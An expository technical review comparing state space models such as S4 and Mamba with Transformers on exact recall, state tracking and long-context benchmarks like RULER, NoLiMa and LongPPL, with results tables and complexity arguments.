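S4D scores 18 points higher than Mamba on the Arena but is clearly worse at predicting text. Differences in training could explain some of the Arena gap, but not S4D's worse results on language, where the models used the same data and architecture. A low Arena score is therefore a poor reason to reject a model intended for text.

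Yu and Erichson think a general sequence model should do well on both language and the Arena, and they consider the gap important for Mamba's "universality and versatility". Their results support this view insofar as B2S6 improves the Arena average by 21 points without any loss on text. The constants it adds slow training by only 2.7%. Lim and Yoon also found that Naju beat Mamba-2 on both the Arena and text, with a perplexity of 26.2 against 28.3 on WikiText-103.

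Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches differently in *Elastic Spectral State Space Models for Train-Once Budgeted Inference*. Their model has fixed long convolutions, and the current token controls only how much each one contributes. With about 1.3 billion weights, it was competitive with separately trained Transformers at predicting text byte by byte. Song and colleagues also report strong results on the Arena.

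These models show that designers do not have to choose between language ability and a good score on the Arena. Having both matters most for a model that will also process sound, sensor readings or pixels, which may contain no equivalent of an unimportant word. For a model that will only process text, an extra 20 points on the Arena may not help, as Mamba and B2S6 have almost the same perplexity.

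## Exact recall and state tracking

Every task in the Long Range Arena requires a single label, which a model can often find by pooling evidence from the whole input. Modeling text also requires exact recall and state tracking, which pooling can't provide. A model needs recall to continue the last page of a contract with the exact name of a tenant given on the first page. It needs state tracking to work out who holds which coin after five people in a story trade coins, even if no sentence gives the answer. Researchers test each ability with small artificial tasks, and an architecture that does well on one kind may do badly on the other.

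### Three tests of recall

| Test | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Selective copying | – c – – a – d – – b | c a d b |
| Induction | b 3 q 7 m 1 d 5 q | 7 |
| Associative recall with many queries | K 7 D 2 R 9 M 4, then R, K, M, D | 9, 7, 4, 2 |

In selective copying, the model must repeat the symbols and skip the blanks. If it writes its answer directly after the input, the four symbols in the example move 9, 7, 6 and 4 places, and these distances change from one example to the next. A fixed kernel can solve fixed-delay copying by timing alone, but it fails at selective copying because the delays vary. The model has to treat blanks and symbols differently, which Mamba can do by keeping its step size near zero on blanks.

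Induction means continuing a pattern that occurred earlier. The example ends with q, and 7 followed the previous q, so the model should predict 7.

The third test requires many such lookups in one pass. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a task in which, whenever a token repeats, the model must output the token that followed it earlier. The same problem occurs in ordinary text. Once an article has mentioned Tim Rice, a good model should predict "Rice" when it reads "Tim" again.

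### How many bits exact copying needs

Suppose a model reads 1,000 tokens, each chosen at random from 64 symbols, and must then repeat them all. Each token carries log2 64 = 6 bits, so the sequence carries 6,000 bits. In general, n tokens chosen this way from an alphabet of V symbols carry n log2 V bits.

A recurrent model's answer depends only on its state at the end of the input. A state of b bits can take 2^b different values, so the model can give at most 2^b different answers. It can therefore copy at most a fraction 2^(b − 6000) of the 2^6000 possible inputs correctly. If the state is ten bits too small, that is fewer than one in a thousand. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved this limit in *Repeat After Me* for every model with a fixed-size state, however many weights it has and however complicated its update is.

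A Transformer avoids the limit because it stores keys and values for every token, so its memory grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues point out that this is close to the minimum memory any model needs for exact copying.

In practice, though, recurrent states are often big enough. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each has 32,000 bits, enough to store about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The counting argument doesn't show whether a model can learn to use that capacity through training.

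### How Transformers learn to copy

A Transformer can copy a string without tracking its position by taking the last few tokens it has written, finding the same run of tokens in the input, and outputting the token that came next there. This can fail only if the run occurs more than once in the input. In a random string of L tokens drawn from V symbols, the chance that any run of n tokens repeats is below L²/V^n. For 1,000 tokens, 64 symbols, and runs of five, that is less than 0.1%. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer Transformer can do this lookup, and that its width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length.

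"Repeat After Me" (2024) trained Transformers, Mamba and an LSTM to copy random strings of letters. The Transformers and Mamba had about 160 million weights each, and the LSTM had 40 million because larger ones were hard to train. On strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba, the better of the two fixed-state models, needed about 100 times as many examples as the Transformers, and the LSTM did not learn the task.

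In a second experiment, all models trained on strings of up to 50 letters until they copied them perfectly. As the strings grew longer than that, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost immediately. The Transformers' accuracy declined more slowly, though those with rotary position encoding did much worse than those with ALiBi or no position encoding. The best Transformer restricted some attention heads to the last few tokens and let others attend anywhere without position information. It copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

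Jelassi and colleagues also checked whether the trained Transformer used the lookup. They put repeated runs of letters in the strings, usually with a different letter after each copy. Accuracy fell only when the repeats were five letters or longer, as one would expect from a model that searches for runs of about five letters.

Another experiment varied how much the model had to remember while keeping the lookup the same. The model received a string and a short run of letters from it, and had to output the letters that followed the run. When the run came after the string, the model had to store the whole string, because any part of it might be needed. Models trained on strings of up to 30 letters behaved as they had in copying. The Transformers lost a little accuracy on strings of up to 100 letters, and the fixed-state models did poorly. When the run came before the string, a model could store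 just the run and check the string for a match. Mamba and the LSTM then handled longer strings perfectly and beat the Transformers that used ALiBi or no position encoding.

The fixed-state models failed in the first version because they had learned a way of storing strings that worked only at the lengths in their training data. Lack of room can't explain the failures, because a string of 100 letters carries about 470 bits, which fifteen 32-bit numbers could hold.

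### Copying and phone books in trained language models

The same difference appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia, a family of Transformers, with Mamba models of similar size, from 410 million to 2.8 billion weights. Both had trained on the Pile, a text collection, with the same tokenizer. At a given size, Mamba generally predicted that text slightly better.

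Even the smallest Pythia was far better than the largest Mamba at repeating a passage of web text. Shuffling the words made the task harder for both, because shuffled text is harder to compress, but it affected Mamba more. The largest Mamba could not reproduce any shuffled passage of 300 tokens, although its state had enough bits in principle to store one.

In the phone-book test, a model receives a list of random names with ten-digit phone numbers, followed by two worked examples, and must then give one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the Pythia model with 410 million weights beat the Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The phone numbers in a 70-entry list contain only about 2,300 bits of information.

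The effect was milder in question answering. On SQuAD, a set of questions about passages of text, the two largest models did about equally well on short passages, but Mamba's score fell faster as the passages got longer. This comparison used only 50 questions. The phone-book result is stronger evidence, and it shows that perplexity, an average over all tokens, can hide a large weakness in recall.

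### How much recall matters for predicting text

Arora and colleagues measured that weakness directly in *Zoology*. They trained 17 language models on the Pile, spanning five architectures and 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Most of the alternatives to attention were gated convolutions, which multiply the output of a long convolution, entry by entry, by a transformed copy of the input. H3, Hyena and RWKV belong to this group, though RWKV is better known as a recurrent model.

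To find the tokens that call for recall, Arora and colleagues looked for pairs of neighbouring tokens that had already appeared earlier in the same input. They left out pairs that had occurred more than 1,250 times in training, such as "of the", because a model could know these by heart. The second token of each remaining pair counts as a recall token. Recall tokens make up 6.4% of the text. These are the perplexities for models with 125 to 169 million weights:

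| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens | Share of gap due to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 | – |
| RWKV | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 | 100% |
| Hyena | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 | 100% |
| H3 | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 | 88% |
| Long convolution, no gating | 16.98 | 25.62 | 16.46 | 40% |

The last column gives the share of each model's gap to attention that would close if it matched attention on recall tokens. RWKV's loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) is 0.97 higher than attention's on these tokens. They make up 6.4% of all tokens, so the difference adds 0.97 × 0.064 = 0.062 to RWKV's average loss, slightly more than the whole gap of 0.056. On the other 93.6% of tokens, RWKV and Hyena predict a little better than attention. On average across their comparisons, Arora and colleagues attribute 82% of the gap to recall. A Hyena model 20 times as large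 as a 70-million-weight Transformer still had a higher perplexity on recall tokens, 3.43 against 2.41.

The 82% comes from a rule of thumb about repeated pairs, which also catches tokens that a model could guess from the topic and misses recall between synonyms. A second experiment supports the interpretation better. Arora and colleagues took BaseConv, a simple gated convolution with about 360 million weights, and added attention in three layers at chosen positions only:

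| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in every layer | 9.44 | 1.98 |
| BaseConv | 11.01 | 5.98 |
| BaseConv, attention at random positions | 12.94 | 6.17 |
| BaseConv, attention where a token has occurred before | 9.54 | 2.35 |
| BaseConv, attention at up to 256 learned positions | 9.59 | 2.61 |
| BaseConv, attention at all positions | 8.59 | 1.95 |

Attention at random positions made the model worse, but attention at repeated tokens closed almost the entire gap, as expected if recall was the missing ability. The version with full attention in three layers even beat the model that used attention in every layer.

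### Why earlier recall tests missed the problem

H3 and Hyena had already passed tests of associative recall, which their designers had used as a guide. Those tests queried one key, always at the end of the input, and used a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires several lookups at different positions and over different distances, with a vocabulary of thousands of tokens.

The main difficulty for a convolution is that the distance between a key and its repetition varies. A convolution gives each distance a fixed weight, so a kernel that links a key to its repetition ten tokens later does not help with another key that recurs after nine. The model needs more features to cover every possible distance.

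For the test with many queries, Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models on sequences of 64 to 512 tokens with a vocabulary of 8,192. Attention solved the task at every length with 64 features per token. The gated convolutions did not exceed 90% accuracy unless they had at least as many features per token as the sequence had tokens. When the researchers let the convolution kernel depend on the input, so that it could weight the distances at which keys recurred, the number of features needed hardly grew with length.

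### Parity and the shuffling of five objects

State tracking often requires very little storage. Parity, the problem of the lamp that each token either flips or leaves alone, needs only one bit. A state of one number can solve it if the token chooses the multiplier:

x_k = a_k x_(k−1), with a_k = −1 for "flip" and a_k = 1 for "leave"

A model can track whether a lamp is on or off by storing x = 1 for "off" and x = −1 for "on", then multiplying x by −1 for each "flip" token and by 1 for each "leave" token. If the lamp starts off, the tokens flip, leave, flip, flip change x to −1, −1, 1, −1, so the lamp ends up on. S4 can't do this in a single layer because its multiplier is the same for every token. Mamba's multiplier depends on the token but always lies between 0 and 1, so it can never change the sign of x.

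A model can also solve parity by counting the flips and checking whether the total is odd, since their order doesn't matter. But the count has to be more exact as the input gets longer. In a 4,000-token input, one more flip changes the average number of flips per token by only 0.00025, yet it must reverse the answer.

Counting no longer works when the order of the updates matters. Suppose objects A to E stand in positions 1 to 5, and each token swaps two positions. Here are the same three swaps in two different orders:

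| Swap | Result | Swap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E | Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E | 3 and 5 | A B E D C |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A | 1 and 3 | E B A D C |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A | 2 and 4 | E D A B C |

Object A ends in position 5 in one case and position 3 in the other. Five objects have 120 possible arrangements, so a model needs to store less than seven bits, compared with 6,000 bits for the copying example. Researchers call this task the S₅ word problem, after the mathematical name for the set of arrangements. S₅ is unrelated to the S5 model.

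### Why S4, Mamba and Transformers share a limit

A recurrent model could do this task by keeping the current arrangement in its state and updating it at each swap. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that, if a widely believed conjecture is true, S4 and Mamba can't track the arrangement for inputs of every length.

The proof concerns how many steps a computation must carry out one after another. Some problems need only a fixed number of parallel rounds, however long the input is. If a basic operation can count many inputs at once, these problems form the class TC⁰, which includes adding up a list. Tracking five objects as they are swapped seems to need more rounds. The swaps can be merged in pairs, as the S5 model merges its updates, but this takes 12 rounds for 4,000 swaps and one more each time the input doubles. Problems that can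 be solved in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the input length form the class NC¹.

The five-object task is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, in the sense that a method that solves it in a fixed number of rounds would give one for every problem in the class. TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ is the conjecture that no such method exists. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* still treated it as an unproved assumption in November 2026.

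Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰. To extend this to state space models, Merrill and colleagues wrote out the state as a sum over earlier tokens:

x_i = Σ_j (A_i A_(i−1) ... A_(j+1)) B_j u_j

The sum is easy to compute in parallel, so how well the whole calculation parallelizes depends on the product of matrices in brackets. In S4, all the matrices are the same, so the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba, the matrices differ but each is diagonal, so the product splits into separate products of ordinary numbers. Both kinds of product need only a fixed number of rounds, which lets these models train quickly on parallel hardware but also limits what they can track.

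Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function to their state at every step. This prevents this rearrangement, so their steps have to run one after another, but they can track five objects with one layer.

The proof assumes that the number of bits in each stored value grows only logarithmically with the input length. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) reaches the same conclusion even when the stored values are far more precise. It also lists formula evaluation among the problems these models cannot solve. ListOps contains a limited form of this problem.

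Neither result rules out success at a particular length, because a model with enough layers can handle any given number of swaps. Both results also cover only a single pass through the model, whereas a language model that writes down the arrangement after every swap gets another pass for each token it writes.

### Testing the prediction

Merrill and colleagues trained models on three tasks with 60 possible states each, so that only the rules for combining updates differed. The first task was addition on a clock with 60 positions, where order doesn't matter. The second combined rearrangements of four objects with a clock of five positions. Order matters in this task, but the problem is still in TC⁰. The third and hardest task used half of the rearrangements of five objects. The models received the correct state as a label after every token, which made learning easier.

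For each sequence length, Merrill and colleagues recorded the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy. An ordinary recurrent network needed one layer for every task and length they tested. On both tasks where order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew.

The theory predicts this for the five-object task but not for the four-object task, which circuits with a fixed number of rounds can solve. Either these models can't express such a solution, or training doesn't find it. S4 and Mamba never needed more layers than the Transformer and often needed fewer, so recurrence gave them some practical advantage even though all three have the same theoretical limit.

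### Repairing the state update

The most direct fix is to compute a full matrix A_k from each token. A swap can then be a matrix that exchanges two entries of the state. Merrill and colleagues built such a model, IDS4. With a single layer, it matched the ordinary recurrent network and could still be trained in parallel. But using a full matrix for every token requires a lot of computation, and long products of such matrices can shrink or explode.

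DeltaNet uses a cheaper matrix. Its state S is a table of numbers that stores values v under keys k. The gated version, Gated DeltaNet, updates it as follows:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

Here α_t is a forget gate between 0 and 1, and β_t sets how strongly the token changes the table. If the key has length 1 and both α_t and β_t are 1, the term in brackets erases whatever the table held under k, and the last term writes v in its place. The rule was designed to help recall by replacing the old value instead of mixing the new one with it.

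The matrix in brackets has the eigenvalues 1 and 1 − β_t, so neither is negative if β_t can't exceed 1. Letting β_t go up to 2 allows an eigenvalue of −1, which turns the erasing step into a reflection. For k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, the matrix I − 2kkᵀ has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it swaps two entries of the state. If the state has only one entry, β = 2 multiplies it by −1, which lets the model solve parity.

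*M²RNN* (2026) reviews how researchers developed state tracking in linear recurrent models. In 2024, Grazzi and colleagues proved that these models can't solve parity with only positive eigenvalues, and found that negative ones made tracking possible. DeltaProduct, introduced in 2025, multiplies several reflections for each token. Each reflection can swap two objects, so k − 1 reflections let the model handle a token that rearranges k objects in any way, such as four reflections for five objects.

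Mamba-3's token-dependent rotations are another way to track state, since a half turn for each flip is enough to solve parity. But two rotations in the same plane give the same result in either order, whereas the order of swaps can matter.

Other designs put the nonlinear function back. *M²RNN* uses it in a recurrent network whose state is a matrix. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) updates part of its state with a fraction that has the old value in both the numerator and the denominator. Two such updates combine into one of the same form, so training can still merge them in pairs. Among the architectures the paper compares that can train in parallel, only this one solved the five-object task without adding layers for longer sequences.

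### Scores on four levels of difficulty

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, which divides tracking problems into four levels, here in terms of variables in a computer program:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Write once | x = 4, and x never changes |
| Overwrite | x = 4, and later x = 2 |
| Self-update | x = x + 3 |
| Swap | x and y exchange values |

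Parity belongs to the third level and the five objects to the fourth. The problems at all four levels come from the same source sequences, so they have the same number of variables and updates.

The first experiment trained models with 275 million weights directly on problems with 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. The Transformers learned the two easiest levels at the training lengths. With rotary encoding they kept working up to roughly ten times those lengths, but without position encoding they failed on longer sequences. They did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet was perfect on the first three levels at every length and also learned swaps at the training lengths. The version with negative eigenvalues could still solve swaps with roughly ten times as many updates, while the version without them failed immediately on longer sequences.

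By the 2024 proof, Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues should fail on self-updates such as parity, but it solved the benchmark's version perfectly. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the StateBench paper gives a construction in which rounding errors let the model alternate between two states. Proofs that assume exact arithmetic therefore do not always predict what a model will learn on real hardware.

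With negative eigenvalues, Gated DeltaNet can in principle track any finite set of states for any length, but the trained model broke down on swaps after a few thousand updates.

### Why the two abilities favour different designs

Exact recall favors a model that keeps everything unchanged until a later token shows what it needs. State tracking requires a model to update its state at every relevant change, after which it can discard the old version. Attention is good at recall because it never overwrites a token, but the model must reconstruct the current state from all past changes. Recurrent networks with nonlinear updates are good at tracking but poor at recall. Ordinary recurrent networks tracked five objects with one layer, but the LSTM could not learn to copy 300 letters.

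The conflict also appears among recurrent models that use a single gate for both keeping and writing. Lim and Yoon show that if such a model keeps 99% of what it holds, it can write with a strength of at most 1%. They compared Naju, which has separate gates, with other models on recalling scattered pairs and on replacing outdated values. All models were tested at 2,048 tokens, four times the training length:

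| Model | Accuracy, keeping pairs | Accuracy, replacing values |
|---|---|---|
| xLSTM | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| GLA, a gated form of linear attention | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Mamba | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Naju | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Lim and Yoon designed both the winning model and the test suite, so tests by other groups would be stronger evidence. Replacing a value is also easier than tracking swaps. Naju multiplies each number in its state by a separate factor between 0 and 1, so Merrill and colleagues' argument should apply to it too.

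Negative eigenvalues do not help with the counting limit, since a fixed-size state holds the same number of bits under any update rule. The simplest way to get both exact recall and state tracking is to combine attention layers with recurrent layers. On StateBench, hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet did about as well as Gated DeltaNet alone, and in Arora and colleagues' experiment, three attention layers supplied most of the missing recall.

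### Whether special tuning can solve toy tests

Critics often object that a designer can tune a model to pass these tests without improving anything else. Results on associative recall support this objection, because H3 and Hyena passed the single-query version but still had trouble with recall in real text. The best copying Transformer used a position encoding that Jelassi and colleagues had devised for their proof about copying. IDS4 started training from matrices close to the identity, which leaves the state unchanged, and this suits tracking.

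The objection is weaker when a model fails. If a model trains directly on a task with plenty of examples and still fails, tuning has not given it an advantage, and where a proof shows that the model cannot do the task, no tuning will help. Conclusions that have been checked on ordinary text are also harder to dismiss. Arora and colleagues started from errors on the Pile and designed their task to reproduce them, and Jelassi and colleagues tested language models that had never trained on phone books.

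Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, made the tracking task more realistic by presenting rearrangements as records of interactive programming sessions. The program changes its variables but prints them only occasionally, so the model no longer gets the correct state after every step. Linear recurrent models that can track state still did well, and Transformers still failed. But when the record hid some of the changes, linear models could do worse than nonlinear ones, a weakness that does not appear in the clean version of the task.

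Passing a test after direct training is also weak evidence of what a model learns from general text. The StateBench paper tested two versions of Olmo 3, a language model with 7 billion weights. One was a Transformer and the other was a hybrid that includes Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues. Both did well on write-once problems and got about 90% of the overwriting problems right. Both scored at chance on swaps at every length, although much smaller models with the same kind of Gated DeltaNet layers had learned swaps from direct training.

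Wording also affected the scores. Small models were nearly perfect on write-once problems in one format but near chance when the same sequences appeared as changes to spreadsheet cells. Four commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, handled the two easier levels well, but their accuracy on self-updates and swaps fell to chance once the inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

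The same paper examined short Python functions from CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, to find out whether real programs make such demands. It counted the steps at which changing a variable could alter the final result. This number is low in write-once and overwriting problems, because later values replace earlier ones, and high in self-update and swap problems. The Python functions formed two main groups, one at each extreme.

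## How long context is tested in trained language models

A model trained on ordinary text has already learned words, grammar and many facts, so researchers can give it a long document and ask a question in plain language without first training it on the task. The Long Range Arena does not suit such models, so language researchers turned to other tests soon after it appeared.

### Why language researchers left the Arena

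Shaham, Segal and colleagues (2022) argued in *SCROLLS* against using the Arena to test trained language models. Only two of its tasks, Text and Retrieval, contain natural language, and both are long mainly because the models read them byte by byte. The Arena cuts each text at 4,000 bytes, which is less than 1,000 words, so it leaves out the distant connections found in a book or a long report. The other tasks consist of pixels or nested arithmetic, and learning from text does little to prepare a model for them. Amos and colleagues' later experiment with Pythia is consistent with this criticism, since pretraining on outside text helped less on the Arena than self-pretraining did.

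SCROLLS combines seven existing datasets of naturally long texts. Models summarise government reports, television scripts and meetings, answer questions about papers and stories, and decide whether a contract supports a statement. The average input ranges from about 1,700 words for the contracts to about 52,000 for a set of books and film scripts.

Shaham and colleagues checked whether the answers draw on distant parts of the input by finding where each pair of neighbouring words in the correct answer first occurs in the document. They then computed the standard deviation of these positions, and the pairs were often hundreds or thousands of words apart. This measure has a weakness similar to that of the attention spans of Tay and colleagues, because a model may not need every passage that shares words with the answer. A pair such as "of the" also counts as much as a name.

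### Why average next-token loss is a weak test

Many researchers measured perplexity on long texts, which requires no questions or answer keys. If a model uses distant text, its perplexity should fall as it receives more of the preceding text. In practice, perplexity soon stops falling. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) found that an LSTM language model made effective use of only about 200 preceding tokens.

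In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested the Routing Transformer, a model with 490 million weights that reads up to 8,192 tokens. It saves computation by letting tokens attend only to others in the same learned group. They gave it passages from old books with different amounts of preceding text and measured perplexity on a few tokens near the end. Adding text beyond 2,000 tokens did not improve perplexity overall. Shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 of the preceding tokens also made no notable difference.

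A version in which each attention layer covered only the previous 256 tokens did worse than the full model by about the same amount at every context length, so most of the full model's advantage came from handling nearby text better.

About a tenth of the tested tokens had last occurred more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and the model's predictions of these kept improving as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. In one novel, it used the heading "Chapter IV", 2,300 tokens earlier, to predict the "V" in the next heading. Changing the earlier heading to "Chapter V" raised the loss on that token by more than 10.

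*Lost in the Middle* (2023) cites a proof that the average gains from distant text must be small if the mutual information between past and future has a fixed limit. For example, if a sequence's statistics don't change over time and its whole past gives at most 1,000 bits of information about its whole future, text more than 10,000 tokens back can lower the average loss by at most 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1 bits per token. Real text may not have such a limit, and even if it does, predicting a single name may depend entirely on the first page.

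A model can have low perplexity without any long memory. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Llama 2, which can process only 4,096 tokens at once, had perplexity comparable to that of models built for long inputs.

### Scoring only the tokens that need distant text

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, kept perplexity but changed which tokens count. A strong reference model predicts each token twice, once from the full text and once from only the last K tokens. The difference measures how much the distant text helped:

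gain = ln P(token | full text) − ln P(token | last K tokens)

A token counts as a key token if its gain is above one threshold and its probability given the full text is above another. The second condition removes tokens that remain hard to predict even with everything available. With made-up probabilities, three tokens might come out like this:

| Next token | Probability, recent text only | Probability, full text | Gain | Key token? |
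|---|---|---|---|---|
| A director's surname, last used 20 pages earlier | 0.01 | 0.60 | 4.1 | Yes |
| "the" | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 | No |
| A misprinted figure | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 3.0 | No, still too unlikely |

LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone. Fang and colleagues checked their method of selecting key tokens on a retrieval test where they knew which tokens contained the answer. The method separated those tokens from the rest with 98.2% accuracy.

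*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) used a K of 4,096 on government reports of about 32,000 tokens and found that only 1.42% of tokens were key tokens. Poor predictions on so few tokens barely change the average across all tokens, as with the recall tokens that Arora and colleagues studied.

*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) seems to contradict this. It reports that doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings, but that count includes improvements of any size, and many may be tiny.

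LongPPL leaves out any token whose distant evidence the reference model fails to use, so it probably favours repeated names over difficult inferences. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) also found the score unstable on texts with fewer than ten key tokens, and excluded those texts. Ordinary perplexity may still be useful for comparing closely related models. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), it tracked long-context scores well among versions of a single Llama 2 model that differed only in how their context had been extended.

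### Planted sentences, from one needle to a chain of facts

Most direct tests hide information in a long text and ask about it. These miniature items show how the demands increase:

| Test | Text hidden in the long input | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | The magic number for Oslo is 7204. | What is the magic number for Oslo? | 7204 |
| RULER, variable tracking | X1 = 12345 … X2 = X1 … X3 = X2 | Which variables equal 12345? | X1, X2, X3 |
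| BABILong | Mary took the ball. … Mary went to the garden. | Where is the ball? | The garden |
| NoLiMa | Lena lives next to the Colosseum. | Who has been to Rome? | Lena |

Greg Kamradt published the best-known needle test in 2023. He placed a sentence about San Francisco in a collection of essays and varied the length of the text and the sentence's position in it. The test is a form of associative recall with a lot of filler and usually only one pair to remember. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) objects that a needle unrelated to its surroundings is easy to find, that the test requires using very little evidence, and that it is too artificial to represent real tasks.

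*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extends the needle test with harder and more varied tasks. Eight of its 13 tasks are needle tests, some with distracting needles, several values for one key, or several questions at once. In the others, a model must follow chains of variables, find the most common words in a long list, or answer questions about a paragraph hidden among unrelated ones. Finding the most common words requires evidence from the whole input.

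Variable tracking is easier than its name suggests. A model has to find the links in the chain, but the variables never change, so the task is at the easiest of StateBench's four levels.

Hsieh and colleagues examined the errors of Yi-34B, a model with a claimed context of 200,000 tokens. It was almost perfect on the plain needle test, but its score fell by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens when the haystack consisted entirely of other needles. Asking for eight needles instead of one lowered the score by about 15 points. When the model had to list common words at 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of its output copied the worked example at the start of the input. Poor retention can't be the only cause of that failure, because the model was no longer doing the task.

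BABILong, which Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues released in 2024, scatters the facts of short invented stories through the text of books. To answer where a ball is, for example, a model must combine the fact that Mary has it with the fact of where she went. If Mary later moves again, the model must use the newer location, so the task requires a little state tracking as well as search. The simple story sentences differ in style from the surrounding prose, though, which may help a model pick them out.

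### Needles that share no words with the question

In all these tests except NoLiMa, the question repeats a word from the hidden text, such as "Oslo" or "ball". Attention can find the repeated word directly. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this repetition. To connect Lena with Rome, a model has to know that the Colosseum is in Rome and recognise that the sentence is relevant.

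Even GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Its score on short inputs shows that it had the necessary knowledge, so the longer text must have made the evidence harder to find or use.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives scores for two small models on both NoLiMa and one of RULER's question-answering tasks. Here and in the following tables, K means a thousand tokens:

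| Model | Test | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RULER questions | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | RULER questions | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |

When the context grows from 4K to 32K tokens, both models lose about ten points on the RULER task. On NoLiMa, the larger model loses more than half of its score and the smaller one loses almost all of it. The same paper adjusts the models' rotary position encoding according to the question, which raises the larger model's NoLiMa score at 4K from 36.7% to 56.5%. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in directing attention to the right sentence.

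### Effective context length

A model's claimed context length is the largest input its developers say it accepts. Its effective context length is the longest input on which it still performs well enough, which depends on the test and the threshold chosen. For the RULER benchmark, Hsieh and colleagues set the threshold at 85.6%, the average score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 4K tokens. A model's effective length is then the longest tested length at which it beats that score.

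Modarressi and colleagues use a relative threshold instead, namely 85% of the model's own score on short inputs. The last column of this table applies that rule to the RULER scores, with the score at 4K as the starting point:

| Model | Claimed | 4K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Effective, fixed threshold | Effective, relative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | 96.7 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 | over 128K | over 128K |
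| GPT-4 | 128K | 96.6 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 64K | 64K |
| Yi-34B | 200K | 93.3 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 83.2 | 77.3 | 32K | 64K |
| GradientAI Llama 3 70B | 1M | 95.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 72.1 | 16K | 64K |
| LWM-7B | 1M | 82.3 | 73.7 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | below 4K | 16K |

The GradientAI model misses the fixed threshold at 32K by 0.2 points, which halves its effective length. Under the relative rule, its effective length is 64K, where it passes by less than 0.1 points. LWM-7B never passes the fixed threshold, although it loses only 17 points between 4K and 128K. The fixed rule tests whether a model is good enough at a given length, while the relative rule comes closer to measuring how well it handles length itself. *100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that separates a model's general ability from its ability to handle long inputs.

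The RULER study tested 17 models, all advertised as supporting at least 32K tokens of context, but only about half were effective at that length. A longer training context didn't guarantee a better result. Qwen2, trained at 32K, ranked near the top, while two models trained at a million tokens did worse.

### Questions about natural documents

*One Thousand and One Pairs* uses statements about books instead of planted evidence. People who have read a book write the statements in pairs, one true and one false, that differ only slightly. For example, a pair might be "Anna burns the letter before her brother returns" and "Anna burns the letter after her brother returns".

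*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) has 503 multiple-choice questions about documents, collections of computer code, long conversations and tables, with inputs from 8,000 to 2 million words. A model might receive three annual reports and have to choose which of four explanations accounts for a change in profit. Guessing gives a score of 25%. Human experts who could search the documents scored 53.7%, but they had only 15 minutes per question, so their score is a weak estimate of what a careful reader can do.

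Scores on natural documents depend on both memory and reasoning. Qwen3-235B-Instruct got 46.7% of the questions right when it answered immediately and 58.3% when it first wrote out its reasoning. The input was the same, so the model gained the 11.6 points by working on it for longer.

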